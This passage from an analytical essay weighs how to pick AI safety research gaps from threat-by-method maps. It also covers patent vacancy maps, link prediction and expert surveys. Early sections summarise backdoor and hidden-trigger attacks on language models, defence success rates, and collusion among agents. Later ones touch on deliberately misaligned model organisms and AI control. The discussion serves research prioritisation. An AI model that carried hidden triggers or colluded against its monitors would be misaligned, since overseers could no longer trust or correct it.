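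Four of the seven blanks are in the last column, which covers drift and dormant attacks. Chu writes that the defence against dormant backdoors belongs at the cognitive layer, through adversarial training and the study of a model's inner workings. The survey describes governance as the only layer with records from enough sessions to catch gradual drift. So the map has defences in the cognitive and governance rows of this column. The four blanks are in other rows, where the survey's account gives little reason to look for a defence.

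Researchers have also studied backdoor defences more than a blank would suggest. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) reviews defences as well as attacks. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes how researchers adapted many earlier backdoor defences to language models. Chu mentions a method that identified known backdoored models with 92.5% accuracy.

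*BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), one of the papers Chu cites to show the scale of the threat, also tests seven defences against it. It gives full results for six of them on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, a small and now old model. In one experiment, a hidden trigger made the model refuse ordinary requests 84% of the time with no defence and 0.1% of the time with the best defence, CleanGen.

In another experiment, the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests. CleanGen left the attack with a 42% success rate, and the other five defences left it between 83% and 86%. Li and colleagues' table of defences gives 96% as the rate with no defence, but its no-defence figures are identical to their results for a different task. Their main results for harmful requests average 84%, so the other five defences apparently achieved nothing. The backdoored models complied with 33% of harmful requests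 even without the trigger, so CleanGen removed about four fifths of the trigger's effect.

The foundation layer's dormant cell therefore has some defences, but they work badly against the more dangerous kind of backdoor. This is more useful to know than a zero, because it tells researchers which problem the existing defences fail on. It also agrees with Chu's broader worry, since the survey cites Hubinger and colleagues' view that no proposed defence reliably removes hidden triggers.

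The ecosystem's cell for drift or dormant attacks is the only one that is empty on both maps. But the survey defines the ecosystem to include downloaded models, and its chapter on that layer discusses downloads that contain backdoors. Chu evidently counted the papers on this subject under other layers. The survey also recommends verifying a model's origin as part of the defence against dormant backdoors, and lists this method among the ecosystem defences. Verification would catch a tampered copy that someone had substituted for the original model, but not a model whose developer had unknowingly trained it on poisoned data.

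For tools, one example is a backdoor that activates when a certain tool is available. The hidden change is in the model, so a defender would examine the model and could ignore the tool. For coordination, Chu describes groups in which some agents gradually become unreliable. In a section on monitoring agents' behaviour, Chu lists coordination among the layers that monitoring protects and says that monitoring can detect drift. But the table of defences lists monitoring only for the cognitive and governance layers. If the table matched the section, there would be six blanks instead of seven.

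The remaining blank is for same-session attacks on the foundation layer, where Chu lists filters as a defence against instant attacks only. But a filter that reads every message can also catch an attack that arrives whole in the tenth message of a session, so the blank is misleading for attacks of that kind. It is fair for an attack split across several messages that each look harmless, because the filter may not recognise it.

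Chu warns that this map records claimed coverage and that actual coverage is worse, so a filled cell is not necessarily better protected than an empty one. For example, the only defence against cross-session attacks through tools is human review, which becomes slower and less careful as the number of actions grows.

### The argument that defences do not transfer

Chu would probably object to counting a defence in one layer as cover for another. The survey includes a proof that this cannot work under certain conditions:

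1. A defence reads data from one layer only.
2. An attack changes data in a different layer only.
3. What the defence reads is therefore the same with or without the attack.
4. So the defence is no more likely to raise an alarm during an attack than at any other time.

The reasoning is correct and applies to some real cases. For example, an audit of an agent's memory cannot detect a backdoor in the model, because the backdoor leaves no trace in memory. The proof also supports the decision to sort attacks by layer. Chu compares two attacks that a widely used industry list puts under the same heading, and shows that the defense against one is to check add-ons before they load, while the defense against the other is to limit what the agent can do with the files it reads.

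The proof cannot show that the seven blanks are gaps, although Chu presents them as the places where it applies. The proof is about layers and does not mention time scales, and every layer on the map has at least one defence. The foundation layer has three classes of defence, all in the instant column. The proof does not imply that these defences stop working in the next column.

The second condition also excludes many of the most important attacks. Chu emphasises that dangerous attacks often cross several layers. For instance, an agent may use a tool to open a document that plants a false instruction in the agent's memory. A defender can stop such an attack at any step, so a good check on memory could block one that began in the tool layer. Chu acknowledges that the proof does not cover these attacks, or defences that read more than one layer.

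Finally, the proof assumes that no two layers share any data. But the survey counts a model's learned numbers as part of the foundation layer and also lists them among the ecosystem's components, so a tool that inspects a downloaded model for backdoors examines both layers at once. This matters most for the cell that is empty on both maps, because the proof gives no reason to think that foundation defences fail there.

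### Five research gaps in other cells

The survey ends with five research gaps, which Chu says the count table locates in its high-risk, low-coverage zone. None of them is in any of the seven undefended cells:

| Research gap | Where Chu places it | Papers there | Classes of defence there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks for cross-session attacks | Memory, cross-session | 6 | 3 |
| Detecting misalignment that emerges over time | Governance, drift or dormant | 3 | 2 |
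| Detecting new forms of secret collusion | Coordination, instant and same session | 11 | 2 |
| Standard inventories of agent components, and certification of add-ons | Ecosystem, instant and same session | 11 | 3 |
| Accountability for what agents do | Governance, all time scales | 11 | 3 |

Only the misalignment gap is entirely inside the sparsely filled corner of the grid, and the accountability gap is partly inside it. The survey says in one place that the misalignment cell has no defences, but its map shows two classes of defence there. Chu explains elsewhere that the map overstates what those two classes can do.

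The gap that Chu would address first, benchmarks for cross-session attacks, is in one of the busier cells. The totals predict 3.6 papers on memory and cross-session attacks, and there are six. Chu's case for this gap depends on the kind of work in the cell. None of the ten agent-security benchmarks in the survey tests an attack that begins in one session and does harm in another, so nobody can compare the defences meant to stop such attacks. The case for better collusion detection is similar. One detector separated colluding agents from honest ones perfectly when the collusion resembled its training examples, but was much less accurate when the agents colluded in new ways. A reader can evaluate both arguments without the grid.

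Chu goes too far in saying that progress against attacks in the two slowest columns cannot be measured. *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (2024) includes tests of poisoned memory and a backdoor, but the backdoor needs no training and so does not meet the survey's definition of a dormant attack. The backdoors in Li and colleagues' benchmark do meet it, which shows that researchers can measure defences against dormant attacks. That benchmark tests language models and not complete agents, which may be why it is missing from Chu's list of ten. The claim was more plausible for cross-session attacks when Chu made it, but the October study of add-on skills has since measured how often these attacks succeed against several agents.

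## Is a possible but empty cell worth filling?

A cell can be possible, not covered by other work and truly empty, and still not be worth a year of research. A zero shows that work is absent, but a problem is neglected only if it gets less work than it deserves. That depends on how much harm the problem could cause and how far research could reduce it. If a fault is harmless, or nobody can do anything about it, it may not need any papers.

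### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, often rank problems by three criteria:

- Importance is the good that would come from solving the whole problem.
- Tractability is the share of the problem that people would solve if they doubled the work on it.
- Neglectedness is the proportion by which one more researcher would increase the work.

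Multiplying the three factors gives a rough value for adding one researcher. Suppose completely solving either of two threats would be worth 100 units. Ten people work on the first threat, and doubling the work would solve 5% of it. One more person is a 10% increase, which would solve about 0.5% of the problem and be worth 0.5 units. The second threat has 200 people working on it, and doubling the work would solve 10% of it. One more person is a 0.5% increase and would be worth 0.05 units.

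The less crowded threat is therefore ten times as good a choice, even though it is less tractable. But if doubling the work on the less crowded threat would solve only 0.1% of the problem, adding one person there would be worth 0.01 units, and the crowded threat would be five times as good a choice.

This formula fails for an empty cell, because going from no researchers to one is an infinite proportional increase. It is better to count everyone working on the threat, including those in neighbouring cells, since their work determines how much of the problem is left. An empty cell in a busy row may belong to a threat that hundreds of people are already working on with other methods. A row with very few papers is better evidence that the threat is neglected.

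*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, the 2024 study that counted company papers, warns that its counts alone cannot identify funding opportunities. A funder would also have to ask whether the approach is promising, has other benefits, or could do harm, and which institution is best placed to pursue it. The study adds that because research success is hard to predict, funders should often back projects that will probably fail but would matter a lot if they worked.

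### Did nobody think of it, or did people decline?

A cell may be blank because nobody thought of the combination, in which case the first person to try it might find something valuable. It may instead be blank because capable people considered the combination and decided against it, which suggests that it is a bad idea.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. A combination has a 20% chance of being good before anyone searches the literature. The first study of a good combination is worth 100 units and a follow-up is worth 10, while studies of a poor combination are worth nothing. Each able person who considers a good combination has a 30% chance of publishing on it. The chance is 5% for a poor combination, because people sometimes misjudge.

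If one person has looked, the calculation goes like this:

1. The combination is good and the cell is blank with probability 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14.
2. The combination is poor and the cell is blank with probability 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76.
3. The chance that a blank hides a good combination is 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.76), or 15.6%.
4. Filling the blank is therefore worth 15.6 units on average.

For n people, 0.7 and 0.95 become 0.7ⁿ and 0.95ⁿ. The table gives the expected value of a new study before the search, and then after the search has found the cell blank or filled:

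| Able people who looked | Before the search | Cell is blank | Cell is filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.6 | 15.6 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 3.8 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 0.06 | 2.8 |

Finding a cell blank slightly raises the estimated value of working on it if one person has looked at it, because the valuable first study is still available. But if ten people have looked, the blank halves the estimate, and a follow-up study in a filled cell becomes the better choice.

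The reason people declined to study a combination matters as well as how many declined. The example assumes that people are more likely to publish on good combinations than on poor ones. But suppose people avoid the subject because it would damage their careers, and the chance of publishing falls to 5% for good and poor combinations alike. A blank is then no evidence of quality either way. Even after ten people have looked, the combination still has a 20% chance of being good, and a first study is worth 20 units instead of 1.2.

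Agent foundations research tries to define concepts such as agency and optimisation precisely, so that people can design AI on firmer principles. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute was historically one of its main proponents, but *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* quotes it as "increasingly pessimistic" that the work would yield significant results in time. Because this judgement comes from people who had spent years on the subject, it should lower a funder's estimate of tractability much more than silence from people who never tried. But it also depends on how much time is left, so someone who expects AI to advance more slowly could reasonably disagree.

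Most blanks come with no explanation, but a funder can ask researchers who work on the threat or the method. They will often know of an abandoned project or a rejected proposal. A blank is more promising if five of them say they have never considered the combination than if five say they tried it without success.

### Why Mendeleev's gaps worked

In 1869 the Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev arranged the known elements in a periodic table by atomic weight and chemical behaviour, and he left blanks where no known element fitted. In 1871 he described in detail the elements that should fill three of them. Chemists later found all three: gallium in 1875, scandium in 1879 and germanium in 1886.

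Mendeleev could describe the missing elements because properties change regularly along both axes of his table. The space that germanium now fills has silicon above it, with an atomic weight of about 28, and tin below it, with 118. On either side are arsenic, with 75, and gallium, which was still undiscovered but which Mendeleev expected to weigh 68. The four weights average 72.25. Mendeleev predicted 72, and the modern value is 72.6. He predicted a density of 5.5 grams per cubic centimetre, and germanium's is 5.3.

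Mendeleev was less successful elsewhere. Late in life he proposed two elements lighter than hydrogen, neither of which exists. One was coronium, which was supposed to explain a green line in the light of the sun's corona. The line actually comes from extremely hot iron. The other was meant to be the ether, a substance that many physicists then thought carried light. He had extended his pattern beyond the range where he had evidence for it.

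Mendeleev also missed a whole family of elements, the noble gases, which include argon and neon. His early tables had no column for them, so there was no blank to prompt a search.

A grid of AI threats and methods usually lacks the regularity of Mendeleev's table. Someone could list the threats in any order without losing information, whereas shuffling the elements would destroy his pattern. Averaging the findings on jailbreaking and sandbagging would not predict the findings for a threat listed between them. A simple test is to cover a filled cell and ask somebody to predict its findings from the neighbouring cells. If they can't, they also can't use an empty cell's position to predict what research there would find.

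The axes can still be useful if they express a cause. In the earlier example of access to models, a developer sees traffic only on its own servers, and from that we can predict which monitoring methods can work. This is closer to Mendeleev's reasoning than a list of topics is, though much less precise.

### Blank areas on patent maps

Companies look for blanks in maps of existing patents, hoping to find inventions nobody has claimed. In *An approach to discovering new technology opportunities*, Lee, Yoon and Park (2008) turned patents into lists of keywords and placed them on a two-dimensional map, so that similar patents lay close together. They looked for large areas with few patents, which they called vacancies. To decide which vacancies were opportunities, they checked each one against criteria such as how critical the technology was and where it was heading.

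The obvious test of whether an empty cell is worth filling is to wait and see whether anyone fills it. Yoon and Magee (2018) came close to this in *Exploring technology opportunities by visualizing patent information based on generative topographic mapping*. They mapped three technologies, one emerging, one stable and one declining. For each, they predicted which vacant cells inventors would develop and compared the predictions with the cells inventors did develop. They report that the predictions performed well for the stable technology.

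That is encouraging for a mature industry, where the next few years may look much like the last few. AI safety is closer to an emerging technology, so expecting the same success there would be unwise. A filled vacancy also may not have been a good opportunity, since companies patent many inventions that never make money.

Another problem is working out what a vacancy means. A cell in a threat-by-method grid at least has two labels, whereas a blank area on a patent map has only coordinates. *Translate patent vacancies into human-readable texts* (2025) calls this an unresolved limitation of such maps and uses a language technique to turn the coordinates into a description of a possible technology. It demonstrates the method on 17,616 patents about lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Engineers can read the resulting description, but they still have to evaluate the technology.

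Miyazawa and Fujii (2026), in *BLANC*, take a different approach. They sort patents in three ways: by what the invention is for, what is new about it, and what benefit it brings. They then look for pairs of categories that often go together in general but seldom do so in patents that mention a chosen keyword. Their measure of association compares the observed number of patents with the number that the totals predict:

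association = log₂(observed / expected) / −log₂(observed share of all patents)

The association score is 0 when the two categories are independent and 1 when they always occur together. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patents contain a certain pair of categories, when five would be expected from the category totals. The score is log₂(4) / −log₂(0.02), or 0.35. If 200 of the patents mention fluorine, and two of those contain the pair when three would be expected, the score among them is −0.09. The drop of 0.44 indicates a possible opportunity to use the pair with fluorine.

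This method has an advantage over counting blanks, because the pair's success elsewhere is evidence that the combination is possible and useful. But the method never selects a completely empty cell, because a pair qualifies only if at least one patent with the keyword already combines the two categories.

Miyazawa and Fujii say that nobody can know in principle which blanks are real opportunities, so they tested the method by creating blanks. They chose combinations known to exist, removed three quarters of the relevant patents, and checked whether the method flagged those combinations. It flagged 34.1% of them in a set of 5,417 machine-learning patents and 27.3% in a set of 1,982 glass patents. In 191 trials where they instead removed the same number of unrelated patents, the method never flagged the original combination.

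The method rarely raises that false alarm, but it misses about two thirds of the gaps that the researchers made. More importantly, every artificial gap had contained real patents, so somebody had already judged the combination worth patenting, and the test cannot measure how often a natural blank is worth filling. In the researchers' one natural example, the method found a use of fluorine to stop glass from warping, which experts at their company had identified independently.

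### Which combinations of AI concepts get filled?

A larger study, *Predicting the Future of AI with AI* (Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues, 2022), followed blanks in AI research itself. It extracted 64,719 concepts from the titles and abstracts of 143,000 papers published from 1992 to 2020, and linked two concepts if both appeared in the title or abstract of the same paper. Of the 2.09 billion possible pairs, about 17.9 million had links and more than 99% were blank.

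The researchers then took lists of ten million pairs that were unlinked one, three or five years before the end of the period, and ten methods ranked the pairs by how likely they were to become linked. Only about 1% to 3% of the pairs did, so the blank for a randomly chosen pair of AI concepts will most likely remain.

The methods ranked pairs much better than chance. When one pair later became linked and another did not, the best method ranked the linked pair higher in up to 93% of cases. For pairs that later appeared together in at least three papers, the figure was about 99.5%.

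A method can score 93% even if most of the links it predicts do not appear. Suppose 2% of pairs become linked, and the method flags 80% of those pairs and 10% of the others, which is roughly what a score of 93% allows. Out of 10,000 pairs, it flags 160 that become linked and 980 that do not. Only 14% of its predictions come true, although that is seven times the base rate.

These concepts are much narrower than the rows and columns of a typical grid, so the base rate for a 300-cell grid is probably higher. A link is also a weak sign of research, since two terms can appear in one abstract by chance.

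The bigger difficulty is that Krenn and colleagues forecast what researchers will do, which may not be what they should do. For each pair of concepts, one of the leading methods relied on how many links each had and how close they were in the network, so it favoured popular concepts with many connections in common. If a funder chose the blanks with the highest predicted chance of being filled, somebody else would probably have done much of that work anyway. The blanks with the lowest chance include the worthless ones, but also any good ones that the field systematically ignores.

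*Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs* (2024) comes somewhat closer to estimating value by predicting which pairs of concepts will be highly cited. A neural network trained on data from 2016 and tested on data from 2019 ranked pairs correctly 94.8% of the time. This could help a researcher who wants to be cited, but citations measure attention from other researchers. A rarely cited safety method that three companies adopt may do more good than a much-cited one that nobody uses.

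### Why researchers avoid new combinations

If researchers tend to avoid new combinations whatever their value, a blank cell is weaker evidence that the idea is bad. Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013) investigated this in biomedical chemistry in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*. They used nearly 6.5 million abstracts to build a network in which two chemicals are linked once a paper has studied both. They then classified each link in later papers as a repeat of a known link, a new link between known chemicals, or a link to a chemical not yet in the network.

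From 1983 to 2008, 85.8% of the links were repeats, 12.4% were new links between known chemicals and 1.8% were jumps. These proportions hardly changed over the period, although the number of unexplored links for every known one rose from 22 to 188. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that chemists may be able to dismiss most of the unexplored links without an experiment, but conclude that scientists were still not taking full advantage of the opportunities.

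Papers that tried something new received more citations on average, though with more variation:

| Type of project | Average citations | Success rate needed to match a repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats only | 8.38 | n/a |
| At least one new link | 11.00 | 76% of the repeat rate |
| At least one new chemical | 12.90 | 65% of the repeat rate |

The last column comes from dividing the average for repeats by the average for the riskier project. For example, if 80% of repeat projects led to a paper, at least 61% of projects with a new link would have to do so to be as rewarding. Foster and colleagues think risky projects are unlikely to succeed that often, so a scientist who wanted citations would usually do better to repeat.

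The researchers could not observe failed projects, so the success rates are a matter of judgement. The higher citations for new work also come only from successful projects, so they are not a reason to expect a typical attempt to fill a blank to do as well.

The researchers also studied the winners of 137 prizes and found that they made new links and introduced new chemicals more often than other scientists. They suggest that people take such risks because they hope for exceptional success.

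Funding and hiring could discourage new combinations further. *Technological impact of biomedical research* (2020) summarises a study that found a systematic bias against novel research proposals, with novelty measured by the share of a proposal's subject-heading pairs that had never appeared together. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019) argues that the way scientists get jobs and set up laboratories may select against those who do risky work. A field could then come to consist mostly of cautious people, even if nobody deliberately avoided risk.

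### Do incentives favour attacks over defences?

Incentives in AI security may leave particular kinds of cell empty. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, argues that researchers get more credit for breaking AI systems than for protecting them. Zhang classified the papers cited in 16 large reviews of AI security and, after removing duplicates, counted 644 on attacks and 518 on defences, a ratio of 1.24. Zhang could calculate the same ratio for 15 of another 21 surveys, where it averaged 2.15.

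Researchers may have less incentive to work on defences because a defence paper has to prove more than an attack paper. An attack paper needs to show only that one system fails under some conditions, while a defence paper has to show that a method works on many systems and against attackers who adapt to it, without making those systems much less useful. Each new model also gives attackers an easy new target, and a later attack can discredit a defence. Zhang adds that academics can demonstrate an attack in a laboratory, while a good defence may require changes to hardware or to a company's product.

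The difference between venues fits this account. Security conferences and journals published 2.1 attack papers for every defence paper in the collection, while AI venues published 1.12. If the imbalance came entirely from the difficulty of defence, we might expect a similar ratio in both. But the venues also attract different topics, which could explain the difference too.

The overall ratio of attack papers to defence papers depends heavily on which reviews Zhang included. One review of attacks on models whose inner workings are hidden cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers, while a review of certified defences cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. With duplicates included, the ratio across all 16 reviews is 1.40. It falls to 1.10 without the first review and rises to 1.92 without the second. The collection is also not a random sample of the field, because it consists of papers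 that reviewers chose to cite.

Zhang does not claim that the two numbers should be equal, and considers two objections. The first is that researchers must understand how systems fail before they can protect them. Zhang accepts this for new areas, but replies that researchers have been mapping some kinds of attack for years, and that the gap widened as the field grew. The second is that good defences exist but companies find them hard to put into practice. Zhang partly accepts this too, and concludes that engineering and adoption, as well as papers, need support. Company secrecy may also explain some of the missing papers.

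If Zhang is right, the emptiness of a defence cell is weaker evidence against filling it than the emptiness of an attack cell. Many able people may have avoided the defence because a year of work could end without a publishable result, even though a success would be very useful. But some of what Zhang describes is simply the difficulty of building defences. If no defence has survived a determined attacker, the next one is less tractable, however journals reward the work.

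### Three categories that companies were expected to avoid

In their 2024 study of company papers, Delaney and colleagues tentatively predicted that companies' incentives would stay weak in the three categories they had flagged: model organisms of misalignment, multi-agent safety and safety by design. People can now compare these predictions with events.

Reviewers found no papers on multi-agent safety or on controlling untrusted AI, but they expected companies to take up control research if outside researchers showed that it was promising. They saw nothing in it that conflicted with the companies' interests. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan later treated AI as an untrusted insider.

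Delaney and colleagues expected research on model organisms, which are deliberately flawed models, to remain unattractive to companies. Publicity about a deliberately deceptive model could alarm people, evidence of deception could encourage regulation, and a company that knew about a fault might look negligent in court. They noted, though, that Anthropic had pioneered this research and might continue it anyway.

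This prediction now looks too pessimistic. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it, and three succeeded. That year, OpenAI researchers also trained models to give bad advice on narrow subjects and studied why the models then misbehaved more widely. Only the Anthropic work fits the exception that Delaney and colleagues allowed for.

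Their prediction for multi-agent safety was more mixed. They thought companies would care more about it as they sold more agents, but that assigning blame would still be a problem. Senior people at Anthropic and Google DeepMind already sat on the board of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a nonprofit that funds such research, which suggested more interest than a count of zero implied.

Events since then have also been mixed. The foundation led the broad report on multi-agent risks by Hammond and colleagues, and Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan left out most harms from interactions between many systems. But later that year, other Google DeepMind researchers proposed ways to make large groups of agents safer. Outsiders have done much to define the subject, though companies have given it some attention.

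Safety by design means building AI in a fundamentally safer way, for example with a mathematical proof that its risk stays below a limit. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to avoid it because it is a long-term bet, is unlikely to improve current products and might require replacing the methods those products depend on. They also noted that a British government agency was putting £59 million into such proofs.

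This prediction has held up best. A prominent later proposal, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, is an AI that explains the world without pursuing goals of its own. Yoshua Bengio, the academic who led the group behind the proposal, founded a nonprofit to develop it.

A few examples are enough to cast doubt on a prediction that companies would avoid a subject, but somebody would have to repeat the 2024 count with the same rules to measure how much they avoid it. Even a correct prediction would not show that the work was worth funding. A philanthropist should worry if companies avoid safety by design because their engineers doubt that it can work, but not if they avoid it because it doesn't help their products.

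### Using expert opinion to rank blanks

Expert surveys can supply some of the information that counts leave out. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts from universities, companies, governments and AI safety institutes estimated how severe the harm from each of 24 risks would be from 2025 to 2030. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts typically answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's.

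If organisations simply continued their existing practices, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. The five with the most severe expected harms were:

- dangerous capabilities in AI systems
- competitive dynamics
- weapons and cyberattacks
- the centralisation of power
- false information.

"Catastrophic" outcomes here include more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, and the collapse of democratic norms. Two risks with the same probability of catastrophe could therefore differ enormously in how much they matter.

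The experts also considered a future in which organisations make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. They still put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. They put it above 5% for all 24 risks.

A reader could use these estimates to decide which rows of a grid to examine first. If two blanks are otherwise similar, the one in the row for weapons and cyberattacks probably deserves attention before one in the row for a milder risk. But the survey gives every cell in a row the same score, so it can't help anyone choose between methods.

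If a risk stays high despite practical efforts, people may need better methods, which would make research more valuable. It is also possible that no method of the kind in the grid would help much. One expert told MIT that the centralisation of power is difficult to reverse "through technical interventions alone". Filling a blank where that risk meets a technical method could therefore be a poor project, even if the risk is one of the most important in the grid.

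Surveys about research directions come closer to rating the cells themselves. In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which had produced the study of company papers, asked 53 specialists to rate 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security for importance and tractability. A low tractability rating from people who know an area can reveal that they considered the work and decided against it, which a count of papers cannot show. But an area with no papers has few specialists, so the ratings are likely to be least reliable for the emptiest cells.
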